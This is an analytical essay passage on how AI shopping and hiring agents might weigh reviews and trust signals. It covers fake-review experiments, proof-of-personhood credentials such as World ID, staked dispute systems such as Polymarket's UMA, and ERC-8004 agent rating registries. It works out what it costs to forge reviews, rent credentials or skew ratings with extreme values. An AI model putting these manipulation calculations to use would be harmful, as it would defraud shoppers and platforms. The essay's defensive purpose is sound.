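*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) measured how fake reviews change what people buy. In the experiment, 10,000 people in the UK shopped for headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners on an imitation of Amazon, with a chance of receiving the product they chose. Each person saw five products at the same price. The consumer organisation Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but the shoppers didn't see these ratings.

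With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose the Don't Buy product. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more, to over one in five. Sloppy fakes worked about as well as careful ones, even when a reviewer admitted being paid. Frequent online shoppers were more affected than occasional ones. Inflated star ratings may sway AI agents even more, since agents responded to ratings far more strongly than people did in the ABxLab experiment.

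A warning with tips on spotting fakes reduced purchases of the Don't Buy product by 23%. Akesson and colleagues put the harm from fake stars and text at about 12 cents per dollar spent, while Gandhi and colleagues estimate a loss of around 1% of the purchase price in their model of Amazon. The Akesson experiment fixed all prices and always included a bad product with fake reviews. In the Gandhi model, shoppers already distrust ratings and honest sellers cut their prices to compete, which offsets part of the harm.

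### AI-written reviews with badges

In July 2025 the company Pangram ran 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon best-sellers through its AI detector (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). The detector flagged 909 of them, or 3%, and 93% of those had the verified-purchase badge. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others.

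Pangram sells this detector, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The total is also small enough that wrongly flagging even 1% of human-written reviews would account for nearly a third of the 909.

Spero takes the 93% as a sign that the badge is no longer reliable, but an AI-written review may come from a real buyer who was short of time or wrote poor English. Spero also doesn't say what share of human-written reviews had the badge. If nearly all of them did, as with the products in the Facebook study, 93% is unremarkable. The survey does show that an agent can't use the badge to tell human writing from machine writing.

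### What the law adds to the bill

Fines are also part of the forger's costs. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) has banned buying or selling fake reviews in the US since October 2024. It also bans payments that depend on a review being positive or negative, which is the arrangement in the Facebook groups. The commission can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break the rule, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on "Fake Reviews"* explains.

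The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If one in 1,000 fake reviews led to that penalty, the law would add $53 to the expected cost of each, which is more than it costs to produce a fake review of the $25 product. At one in 100,000, it would add 53 cents. Nobody has published the real rate, but it is probably low. The National Law Review reports that the commission's staff sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, but the letters were not findings that anyone had broken the rule. Many sellers are also hard to reach. In the Facebook study, 84% of the products whose sellers appeared in US trademark records had sellers in China.

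In a larger case, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle several claims by the commission, according to Newsroom America. One claim was that SHEIN had suppressed negative reviews, a practice that removes some of the evidence an agent should value most.

A 2024 law lets the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fine companies directly. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports over £11.8 million in fines between April and October 2026, but the settled cases she describes mostly concern pricing. Five investigations into misleading reviews, including ones into Autotrader and Just Eat, were still open in October.

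The UK authority also expects businesses that host reviews to have effective systems against misleading ones. The US ban on fake reviews exempts platforms that merely host reviews they didn't buy, as BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Reviews, Testimonials* (2024) notes. The difference matters because better detection by a platform raises the cost of faking reviews for every seller, while a fine raises it only for the seller fined. Osborne recommends penalties and duties for social media sites as well, since much of the recruiting takes place there.

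### Cheap products and expensive ones

The table applies the refund formula to five products, assuming an 8% Amazon commission, no extra payment to the reviewer and no fines. The $25 product is the researchers' example, and the others are invented.

| Product | Cost to make | One badged fake | One thousand | Extra sales to recover one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 phone case | $2 | $3.75 | $3,700 | 0.5 |
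| $25 household gadget | $15 | $19.37 | $19,400 | 2.4 |
| $80 shoes, cheaply made | $20 | $34 | $34,000 | 0.6 |
| $80 shoes, well made | $64 | $78 | $78,000 | 8.1 |
| $1,000 laptop | $800 | $975 | $975,000 | 8.1 |

The shoe seller in the earlier example needed 100 fake reviews to gain 500 sales. At these costs, the maker of the better shoes would spend $7,800 on badged reviews to earn $4,800, so it wouldn't buy them. The maker of the cheap pair would spend $3,400 to earn $26,800. An agent sees the same price and badges for both pairs and usually can't find out what either cost to make.

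The last column doesn't depend on price, because fake reviews of a more expensive product cost more and each sale also earns more. But He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found far fewer high-priced products among those whose sellers bought reviews than among their competitors. One likely reason is that the reviewer of a $1,000 product has to trust a stranger to refund the money. Expensive products also tend to sell fewer units, so each fake review reaches fewer shoppers. Brushing weakens the deterrent effect of a high price, since a seller who mails a trinket instead of a laptop loses only about $146 in tax and commission, plus postage.

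Where nearly every review has a badge, an agent should ignore the reviews without one and use the badge on the others to estimate the minimum cost of faking each. A seller could fake fifty badged five-star reviews of the phone case for $190. Fifty for the laptop would cost at least $7,300, and nearly $49,000 if the reviewers kept the laptops.

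## Proof of personhood

A seller can fake a badged review of a $10 phone case for less than $4, so requiring a purchase does little to limit fake reviews of cheap goods. Another approach is to limit how many accounts, votes or reviews each person can have. Proof of personhood aims to do this by giving each person one credential, ideally without revealing who they are.

A shop could enforce the same limit by asking every reviewer for a passport. But it would then hold thousands of people's documents, and someone considering a review of an HIV test or a former employer might prefer not to post one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that many sites that check identity accept a selfie with an ID card, which AI tools can now forge.

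The proposal has two requirements. First, an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and either make it expire or regularly check that the original holder still has it. Second, the holder must be able to use the credential unlinkably. A website learns only that a visitor has a valid credential, and nobody can use it to connect the visitor's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

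The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can exclude people or dictate what data they hand over. One person could therefore hold a few credentials, which Adler and colleagues accept in order to give people a choice of issuer.

### From enrolment to proof

The largest system is World ID, built by Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a white sphere that photographs the face and irises. The system turns the iris pattern into a code of 12,800 digits, according to Fortune (2026).

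The system then checks whether the new code duplicates an existing one. Two scans of the same eye never match perfectly, because the light and angle vary, so the system measures how many digits differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half of their digits, and codes from the same eye in far fewer. The system refuses the enrolment if the new code differs from an existing one in too few digits.

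In the design Adler and colleagues sketch, the person's phone then creates a pair of long numbers called keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid credentials. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the matching public key.

The phone proves itself to a website with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. For a credential, the statement is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on this list." If the phone revealed its own public key instead, two websites could compare keys and recognise the same visitor. The usual illustration of a zero-knowledge proof is a circular tunnel with a locked door at the far end. Someone who claims to know the door's code walks in by the left or right path, out of sight of a tester, who then calls out the side on which they must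 emerge. A person who knows the code can always comply, while a bluffer succeeds half the time. A bluffer has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds in a row, and the tester never learns the code.

That proof alone would let one person open 1,000 accounts, since the website couldn't tell the visits apart. The phone therefore also sends a code called a nullifier:

nullifier = hash(private key, name of the website)

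The proof covers this calculation too, so the phone can't make up a number. A person always has the same nullifier on a given shopping site, so the site can refuse them a second account or keep them out after a ban. On another site, the same private key gives an unrelated nullifier. This is close to what Friedman and Resnick wanted in 2001, one permanent pseudonym per person in each community.

A site could also include the product's name in the hash, which would limit each person to one review per product without linking that person's reviews to each other. This would protect reviewers better, but an agent reading the site could no longer see that the same person had given five stars to 40 products from one brand. World has also been strengthening anonymity. *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) reports that World's April 2026 upgrade added nullifiers that work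 only once.

### Four ways to tell people apart

An issuer can check for duplicates using biometrics, documents, acquaintances or attendance at an event. The cryptography works in much the same way whichever method the issuer uses.

Government documents can support proof of personhood without a new scan. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed details, and software can build a zero-knowledge proof from those details. British Columbia already issues a similar credential. India's Aadhaar system uses biometrics and has enrolled more than 1.3 billion residents, giving each a unique 12-digit number, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. But Aadhaar is an identity system that records names and addresses, so it doesn't offer anonymity by itself.

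A vouching network admits people whom existing members recognise, and often analyses the resulting trust graph. It can be good at showing that someone exists, but Adler and colleagues note that it struggles to ensure each person has only one credential. Someone might get one through colleagues and another through a football club.

The simplest method is a "pseudonym party", which Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed in 2008. Everyone gathers at the same time, in one place or several, and each person receives one token. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, so the organisers don't need scans, documents or stored data. The method is a physical version of Douceur's rule that a system must test everyone simultaneously.

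| Method | How one person could get two credentials | Who has trouble enrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | The system misses a match, or someone tampers with the device | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one |
| Government document | The person has two nationalities or bribes an official | People without papers |
| Vouching | Separate groups of friends each vouch | Newcomers and people with few contacts |
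| Simultaneous event | An organiser invents an attendee | People who can't come at the set time |

### World ID in late 2026

The counter on Tools for Humanity's website shows 18,038,855 unique humans, about one person in 450 worldwide. World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Among earlier rivals, Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members and Idena had a few thousand in 2022.

World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to enrol, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). After layoffs this year, the company turned to businesses. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes plans to charge the apps that check credentials and to concentrate on the US, the UK, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

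In October, World launched a set of tools for banks that combine checks that a living person is in front of the camera with cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). World named no bank as a customer, according to Torpey (2026), *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. Pantera Capital and Bain Capital were among the first partners for World's new Zoom product. Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had bought World's cryptocurrency, so the two firms' adoption is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a company with no stake in World would be.

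The Zoom product compares the Orb's photo, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video. One check lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend this to 30 days, so a badge may be weak evidence of who is on camera today.

Roberts (2026), in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, writes that the badge also signals that participants are who they claim to be. The three images can show that the face on the call is the one the Orb scanned, but something else has to connect that face to a name. An employer that enrols its own staff could make that connection, but an agent that meets a stranger with the same badge couldn't.

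### Renting a person

A forger who can't create fake people can still pay real ones for their identities. In May 2023, news outlets reported a black market for World IDs in China, where some IDs registered by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya sold for as little as $30. Idena required its members to solve puzzles at the same time to prove they were separate people, but in 2024 Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman described how operators paid real people to take part and controlled their accounts.

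If r is the price of using one person's credentials and k is the number of voices a site allows each person, then

cost of 1,000 false voices ≈ 1,000 × r / k

If a forger pays $30 per person and each person has one voice, a thousand false voices cost $30,000, compared with $120 for a thousand phone verifications for Amazon accounts. If the site accepts credentials from three issuers and allows three accounts for each, each person has nine voices (k = 9) and the cost falls to about $3,300. The forger's own credentials supply the first k voices for free.

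The forger can also spread the rent across sites. If the same 1,000 people serve on 20 sites that each allow one voice per person, the cost per site is $1,500. Unlinkable use makes this harder to catch, because the sites can't compare nullifiers to see that they share the same visitors.

Adler and colleagues foresaw "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots. They modeled these on the existing trade in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Human workers solve them for fractions of a cent each. Adler and colleagues propose limiting each credential's use at each site, so that a worker can't sell the same check thousands of times. They also propose expiry dates and repeated checks on the holder. In September 2024, World began piloting a check of this type that compares a live selfie with the Orb's photo.

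Repeated checks should raise r, because someone who sells a credential has to keep passing them after the sale. Checking only when someone opens an account helps much less. The threat of a ban also raises r, but only for people who value the site. Someone who would lose $200 from a ban, and has a 10% chance of being caught, should want at least $20 for the risk. Someone in another country who never uses the site loses nothing, so forgers will find the cheapest credentials among people with no use for them. Paying people to enrol probably increases the number of such people. Freethink's *How proof-of-human tech could save the internet* reports that new members could claim 40 of World's tokens, then worth about $46.

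A violent partner, an employer or a criminal gang could also force someone to hand over a credential. If using it required a selfie check, they would need the victim present but could force them to take the selfie. The victim could ask the issuer to cancel the credential and issue another, but if that is too easy, people who sold theirs can claim to have lost it and get a second one to sell. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this tension between helping victims and preventing sales, and no set of rules removes it.

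### Errors in the duplicate check

A duplicate check can wrongly reject a new person or wrongly accept someone who has already enrolled. Wrong rejections become more common as the system grows, because each newcomer has to differ from everyone already in it. If two different people match with probability f, and N people have enrolled, then

chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer ≈ N × f

when the result is small. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger can unlock someone's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million. That is good enough for a phone, which compares a face with one owner's. At one in a million, a newcomer to a system of 18 million would match about 18 strangers. To reject fewer than one newcomer in 1,000 at that size, f has to be below one in 18 billion, and for 8 billion people it has to be below one in 8 trillion. This is why World scans irises, which carry far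 more distinguishing detail than faces do.

A stricter definition of a match reduces wrong rejections but lets more duplicates through. Suppose 1% of people who return for a second credential succeed. A forger would need about 100,000 visits to collect 1,000 extra credentials, which is impractical if each visit requires standing in front of an Orb. The greater danger is a trick that works every time, such as tampering with a device. Adrian Ludwig of Tools for Humanity told Freethink that the company had to build its own hardware to meet the requirements for uniqueness, security and privacy. The company has published the Orb's schematics, but as Adler and colleagues note, publishing plans doesn't fully establish that a particular device follows them.

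Biometric accuracy can also differ between demographic groups. A person the system wrongly rejects has to convince the issuer that they have never enrolled, and a lenient appeals process would give forgers another way to enroll.

### If the issuer cheats

An issuer can add public keys to its list without scanning anyone, so it can invent a thousand people at almost no expense. Websites can't distinguish these fake people from real ones, because the zero-knowledge proof protects users' privacy by hiding which key each visitor holds.

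Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. Roberts quotes Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, as saying "everything is open source and auditable." Open code lets outsiders check what the software is supposed to do, but an auditor still has to confirm that each key belonged to a living person. Simple counts can reveal crude fraud, such as 15,000 credentials from a town of 10,000 people.

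Having several issuers to choose from helps users more than it helps websites. A site that accepts five issuers is as vulnerable to fake accounts as if it accepted only the least honest one, unless it limits how many accounts each issuer can supply. An agent should therefore give little weight to a "verified human" label that doesn't name the issuer.

### Regulators and biometric data

Several authorities have acted against World's collection of biometric data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive." In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent with tokens. The Philippines' privacy commission reached a similar conclusion about tokens that October. Biometric Update also lists bans or enforcement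 in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Portugal and South Korea, though authorities have lifted some earlier restrictions.

Regulators have also targeted companies other than World. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that the identity company Yoti said it would halt the app there in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. An appeal could bring the app back.

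World replies that it learns less about people than an ordinary identity check does. It says the Orb tells people apart "without knowing who someone is," and according to Roberts the system has no central database of individuals and encrypts its records so that the company can't read them. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that the company will track people, but it doesn't address the Kenyan and Philippine objection that offering money to people who need it undermines their consent. World could meet that objection by no longer paying people to enrol, but its growth would probably slow.

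### People without a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues warn that systems based on government IDs would initially leave many of them out. Women, rural communities and people with less education are the most affected, according to ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents.

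Biometric enrolment requires access to a scanner, even if, as supporters argue, nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to one of its Orb scanners, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. The company is shrinking its presence in most of its markets, although it also plans a self-service Orb. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional for basic services and supporting several ways to enrol.

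When proof of personhood is optional, the weight an agent should give to a missing proof depends on how many honest people have one. Adler and colleagues argue that once honest people can easily show a proof, not having one will become suspicious. That point is still far off. Suppose one in 500 honest reviewers has a proof, compared with one in 10,000 fake accounts. Having a proof then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of an honest account, while lacking one has a ratio of 0.998, which is practically no evidence. An agent that ignored everyone without a proof would throw away 99.8% of the honest reviews.

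### What one voice is worth

Proof of personhood limits how many accounts one party can have on a site without hiring other people. It doesn't show that the holder wrote the text, saw the product or is telling the truth. The recruits in the Facebook groups need only one account each, so the seller of the $25 gadget would still pay $19.37 per review. Brushing would be harder, because a seller who controls 100 buyer accounts would need credentials from 100 people.

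A purchase badge and a proof of personhood work better together, because the badge makes each review cost money and the proof makes it harder for one person to write many reviews. The proof matters more for a cheap product such as a phone case, and the badge matters more for an expensive one such as a laptop.

An agent reading reviews also depends on how the site uses the credentials. The agent usually sees only a label, not the nullifiers, so it can't count the people behind the reviews. If the site allows three accounts per person, 300 "verified human" reviews could come from 100 people. If the site checks personhood only when an account opens, some accounts may since have been transferred to other people.

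### When an agent carries the proof

In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets people with a World ID delegate their proof to AI agents. World calls the result a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Snow (2026) observes in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that the company, which promised to protect humans from bots, now helps bots "borrow a person's humanity."

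A website that offers one free trial per person may not care whether the person or their software signs up, as long as nobody gets 1,000 trials. One person can delegate to several agents, as Blockchain News explains, and a site can ask for proof of personhood alongside a payment or instead of one. If the site links all of a person's agents to one nullifier, it can count them as a single participant. Such a rule would have counted Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents as at most about 17,000 participants, without anyone having to learn the owners' names.

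Delegation also gives the site someone to hold responsible. If an agent spams or cheats, the site can suspend its owner's credential, and the owner can't return with a new agent. This doesn't help a victim who wants to sue, since the proof doesn't name the owner. Adler and colleagues expect some uses to need a system that identifies the person or company behind an agent.

But delegation may make renting easier. According to Unchained, a user connects an agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw by linking their proof through a web tool and generating an API key, a string of characters that software presents to gain access. Anyone with a copy of an API key can generally use it until its owner cancels it, so a person could rent out a key without appearing on camera again, unless the system requires fresh checks. A site can require a fresh check before an important action, but then the user has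 to be present, which defeats much of the purpose of sending an agent.

A delegated proof shows that a human authorised the agent at some point, but not that the human chose or read the agent's words before it posted them. If the user's agent buys the waterproof shoes and posts a five-star review the same evening, the review could carry a genuine purchase badge and proof of personhood before anyone has worn the shoes in the rain.

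## Reputation backed by money at stake

Someone who gives a pair of shoes a five-star review loses nothing if the shoes leak a week later. They would if they had put up a stake, which is money, or a reputation worth money, that a party offers with a statement and loses if the statement turns out to be false.

### From deposit to verdict

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, relies on deposits of this kind to decide who won. Each bet is a market in "Yes" and "No" tokens, and a token on the winning side pays $1. After the event, someone has to report the result. Polymarket uses a system called UMA for this, which accepts any reported result that nobody disputes.

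In early 2025 anyone could propose an answer by posting a $750 bond, according to CoinGlass' *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution*. Others then have between two hours and two days to challenge it, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). The answer stands unless someone objects, in which case holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on it, which takes another two to four days. Those who vote for the losing answer lose some of their staked tokens.

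Few answers reach a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges in another set of Polymarket data concerned answers proposed too early, many of which may have been honest mistakes. The low dispute rate is encouraging, but it would also be low if many proposals were false and nobody checked them.

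### How large the deposit has to be

A deposit deters a lie if

chance of being caught × stake > gain from lying

Suppose a seller would pay a testing lab $200 to state falsely that a pair of shoes stayed dry for an hour under a sprinkler. The lab has put up a stake that it loses if someone repeats the test and proves it wrong. If the chance of that is one in four, the stake has to exceed $800 for lying to lose money on average, because 0.25 × $800 = $200. If the seller pays only after the challenge window closes, a lab that gets caught doesn't receive the $200 either. The stake then only has to exceed $600, because 0.25 × $600 = 0.75 × $200.

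An honest lab also risks losing its stake, because the judge might wrongly rule against it. If that happens 1% of the time, an $800 stake costs an honest lab $8 on average, plus lost interest, while it costs a dishonest lab $200. The gap that Spence's condition requires comes entirely from the judge's accuracy. If honest and dishonest labs lost their stakes equally often, no stake would distinguish them, however large it was.

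How much a forger expects to lose depends on enforcement as much as on the size of the stake. With a $100 stake, if challengers catch one lie in ten, the forger loses an average of $10 per false statement, or $10,000 for a thousand. If they catch one in a hundred, the average loss falls to $1 per statement, or $1,000 for a thousand. If nobody checks, the forger gets every deposit back. Posting a thousand statements at once would tie up $100,000, but a forger who posts them one at a time can reuse the same $100 each time a challenge window closes. An agent that sees a $100 stake should find out how often the judge has actually taken a liar's stake.

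Someone also has to catch the false statements. If repeating the sprinkler test costs a challenger $20, and a successful challenger receives half of the $800 stake, checking at random covers its cost only when at least one statement in 20 is false. Below that rate people stop checking, which makes lying safer again. A betting site has an advantage because everyone who would lose money from a false result has a reason to challenge it, while a shopper with one pair of leaky shoes has much less reason to challenge a false statement.

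On Polymarket, the chance that a challenge will succeed deters false proposals far more than the bond does. Suppose someone buys 100,000 "Yes" tokens at 5 cents each when the answer is clearly "No", then posts a $750 bond to propose "Yes". If the proposal succeeds, the $5,000 of tokens becomes worth $100,000. If it fails, the proposer loses the $5,000 and the bond. The scheme loses money on average if challenges defeat it more than 94.3% of the time. Without the bond, that threshold would be 95%.

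### A vote on a mineral deal

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the US before April. The two countries had not reached an agreement when someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome. Others challenged this, but the token holders still voted for "Yes".

One of the five largest stakers, with about 1.3 million UMA tokens, voted "Yes", according to Cryptonewz (2025). A trader quoted by CoinGlass alleged that one person cast 5 million votes, a quarter of the total, from three accounts. Even if that is true, a quarter is not enough to win, so other holders must have voted the same way.

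The voters may have had a financial reason. *SoK* (2025), a survey, points out that token votes reward people for agreeing with the majority, whether or not it is right. The truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on, but voters may abandon it if they expect a large token holder to win the vote with a different answer. UMA collects sealed votes and opens them later, which should weaken this effect, though a large holder can still announce its vote in advance.

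UMA's supporters replied that this was not a governance attack and that the service had worked. According to Cryptonewz, Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure", refused refunds and stood by the voting process. The supporters have a point, because the vote followed the rules. According to Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, nobody seems to have made much money from it either, which would be unusual for a theft.

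But the problem lies in the rules, which treat the winning answer as correct by definition, so the holders liable to a penalty were those who had voted "No". Liu and colleagues object that such systems have no independent check on the vote. The systems' main protection is that a corrupt result should lower the price of the attackers' own tokens. That loss is unrelated to what the attackers can gain from a particular market, and none of it compensates the people who lost their bets.

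Liu and colleagues would let anyone appeal a vote to a second, more trusted judge, who could take the stakes behind a false answer and use them as compensation. For this to deter an attack, the money at risk has to match the prize:

total stake × share of votes needed to win ≥ gain from a false result

If attackers need 65% of the votes and could gain $1 million, voters must have staked at least $1.54 million on that market. The same money can't count in full for several markets at once. If it backed ten such markets, the attackers could gain $10 million and lose only $1 million, so the design limits how much each voter's stake can cover. It also pays voters for checking. In a simulation with moderate checking costs, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets that the design could secure.

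The proof that cheating doesn't pay assumes that someone appeals every manipulated vote and that the second judge rules correctly. The system therefore still needs a trustworthy judge, but that judge has to hear far fewer cases.

A judge also needs a clear question. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications that market creators issued after writing their rules. Stakes work well for statements with a definite test, such as whether a shoe stayed dry for an hour, but poorly for "these shoes are comfortable", because no judge could fairly take a reviewer's money for saying that.

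### Splitting a stake

When influence is proportional to stake, an attacker gains no influence by creating fake identities, just as a Bitcoin miner gains nothing by using more names. UMA weights votes by tokens, so the alleged voter's 5 million tokens would count the same whether they were split across three accounts or 3,000.

Any rule that gives small stakes more weight per dollar removes this protection. If a voter's weight were the square root of the deposit, $10,000 in one name would carry 100 votes. The same money split among 100 names would carry 10 votes in each, or 1,000 in all.

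Proportional influence favors the wealthy. If ratings worked this way, a shoe company with $1 million would outvote 10,000 customers who had worn the shoes and staked $50 each. When *SoK* appeared, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the 13 largest controlled over 65%, enough to pass a result. These wallets may belong to even fewer people, since one person can own several. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) notes that low turnout makes this worse, because a small group can then decide the outcome. A successful attack may also lower the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

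### ERC-8004's three registries

AI agents that hire and pay one another need some way to choose among strangers. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent identities and feedback, came from authors at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It defines three public registries, which Singh (2026) describes in *What is ERC-8004?*:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services.
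- The Reputation Registry stores the ratings that others give the agent.
- The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat a task and compare the results, with a stake that it loses if it reports dishonestly.

Only the Validation Registry involves stakes, and it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, using data up to May 13, 2026. The ratings they examined required no stake. Anyone can rate an agent without having used it, unless they own or operate it. An owner can get around that ban by opening another account.

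Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* were stricter. In the first (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but included a warning that fake identities could still inflate them. The deployed version has neither rule. Authorisation had a weakness, since an agent could withhold it from clients who seemed likely to complain. But without the limit on scores, a single rating can do much more damage.

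### Ratings without a stake

The table shows what Xiong and colleagues found on the three chains. A thousand ratings are priced at the median cost of one.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings with no declared proof of payment or of a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
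| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| A thousand ratings | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

On all three chains, one extra rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent's score to 90, so making that agent look trustworthy cost as much as a single rating.

On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. That ratio uses the agent's past income, which is not the same as a forger's profit, and $0.70 is a small incentive. But the average was $16.74, so some agents earned far more, and a false rating costs the same however much its target earns.

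During the study period, 94% of the reviewers on Base made no payment of the type these agents accept, so most of them can't have been customers who paid that way. Missing receipts alone wouldn't show this, because genuine clients may not have attached them.

Singh recommends relying on ratings that come with a payment receipt, but that would not have helped on Base, where Xiong and colleagues flagged the same share of ratings, 92.6%, with a declared receipt as with no evidence. The registry doesn't check receipts. Of the 770 declared receipts on Base, 669 led to a real payment, but all except one of these payments went into a shared holding account, so the transfer doesn't show which agent the reviewer hired. An owner can also pay their own agent, much as sellers refund buyers whose reviews carry a purchase badge. A careful agent would at least check that the money reached the agent under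 review before the rating appeared.

### Means and medians

The registry's own summary function takes the mean of whatever ratings the reader selects. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and a forger wants to raise the mean to a target t by adding ratings at the maximum, max. The number needed is

k = n × (t − m) / (max − t), rounded up

If n existing ratings average m, they fall short of a target average t by n × (t − m) points in total, and each new maximum rating makes up max − t of those points. The number of new ratings needed, k, is the first quantity divided by the second. With ten ratings averaging 85, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, k is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5.

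Most agents have only a few ratings, so 68% to 88% of those in the analysis, depending on the chain, could reach an average of 90 with five or fewer false ratings. A long record makes the attack more expensive, but not by much at these prices. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 85 would need 500 false ones to reach 90, which would cost $1.35 on Base.

That calculation assumes a maximum of 100. The deployed registry accepts values up to 10^38, positive or negative, so one rating can move the mean to any level a forger would want:

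value of the false rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9. A single forged rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. Additional honest ratings would not protect it, because a forger could enter a larger negative number.

Averages can also be wrong even when no one has forged any values. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 recorded an agent's revenue, so averaging everything would mix dollars with scores.

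A median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is much harder to move. If five honest ratings are 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95, one false rating of a million raises the mean from 84 to about 166,737 but the median only from 85 to 87.5. Four such ratings would raise the median to 95, the highest honest value. With a fifth, half the ratings would be false, and the forger could push the median as high as they liked.

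A median protects against a few extreme values but doesn't raise the price of a rating. If an agent has ten ratings of exactly 85, lifting its median to 90 takes ten false ratings, which cost 2.7 cents on Base, while lifting its mean to 90 takes five. A median can even be easier to manipulate than a mean when honest ratings are split. With six ratings of 0 and five of 100, two false ratings of 100 move the median from 0 to 100 but the mean only from 45 to 54.

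A median is also useless when there is only one opinion. According to *rating changes*, a page from the little-known tracking service ASPERN, 217,859 of the 236,802 rated agents it covered had only one rater around the start of December 2026.

### Tracing reviewers through their money

A new blockchain account usually needs some cryptocurrency to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first sent it money, and flagged the whole group when several reviewers shared the same source, on one chain or across chains.

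This method could flag innocent people. Thousands of unrelated customers may withdraw their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange, which would make them look like one forger. The method excludes funding sources that are smart contracts (programs on a blockchain), but Xiong and colleagues don't describe a step that excludes exchanges. Excluding smart contracts can also make the method miss forgers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again.

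Some flagged groups of reviewers clearly acted together, though not always to promote agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. For agents on that chain with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 9 points. This pattern looks more like an automated scoring service than a paid campaign. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points. They reached 26% of all rated agents but 81% of the agents with a valid file and a listed service, which are the ones a forger would target.

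For an agent counting opinions, the motive makes little difference. Twenty accounts under one operator supply one opinion, even if the operator is honest.

### Adding a stake

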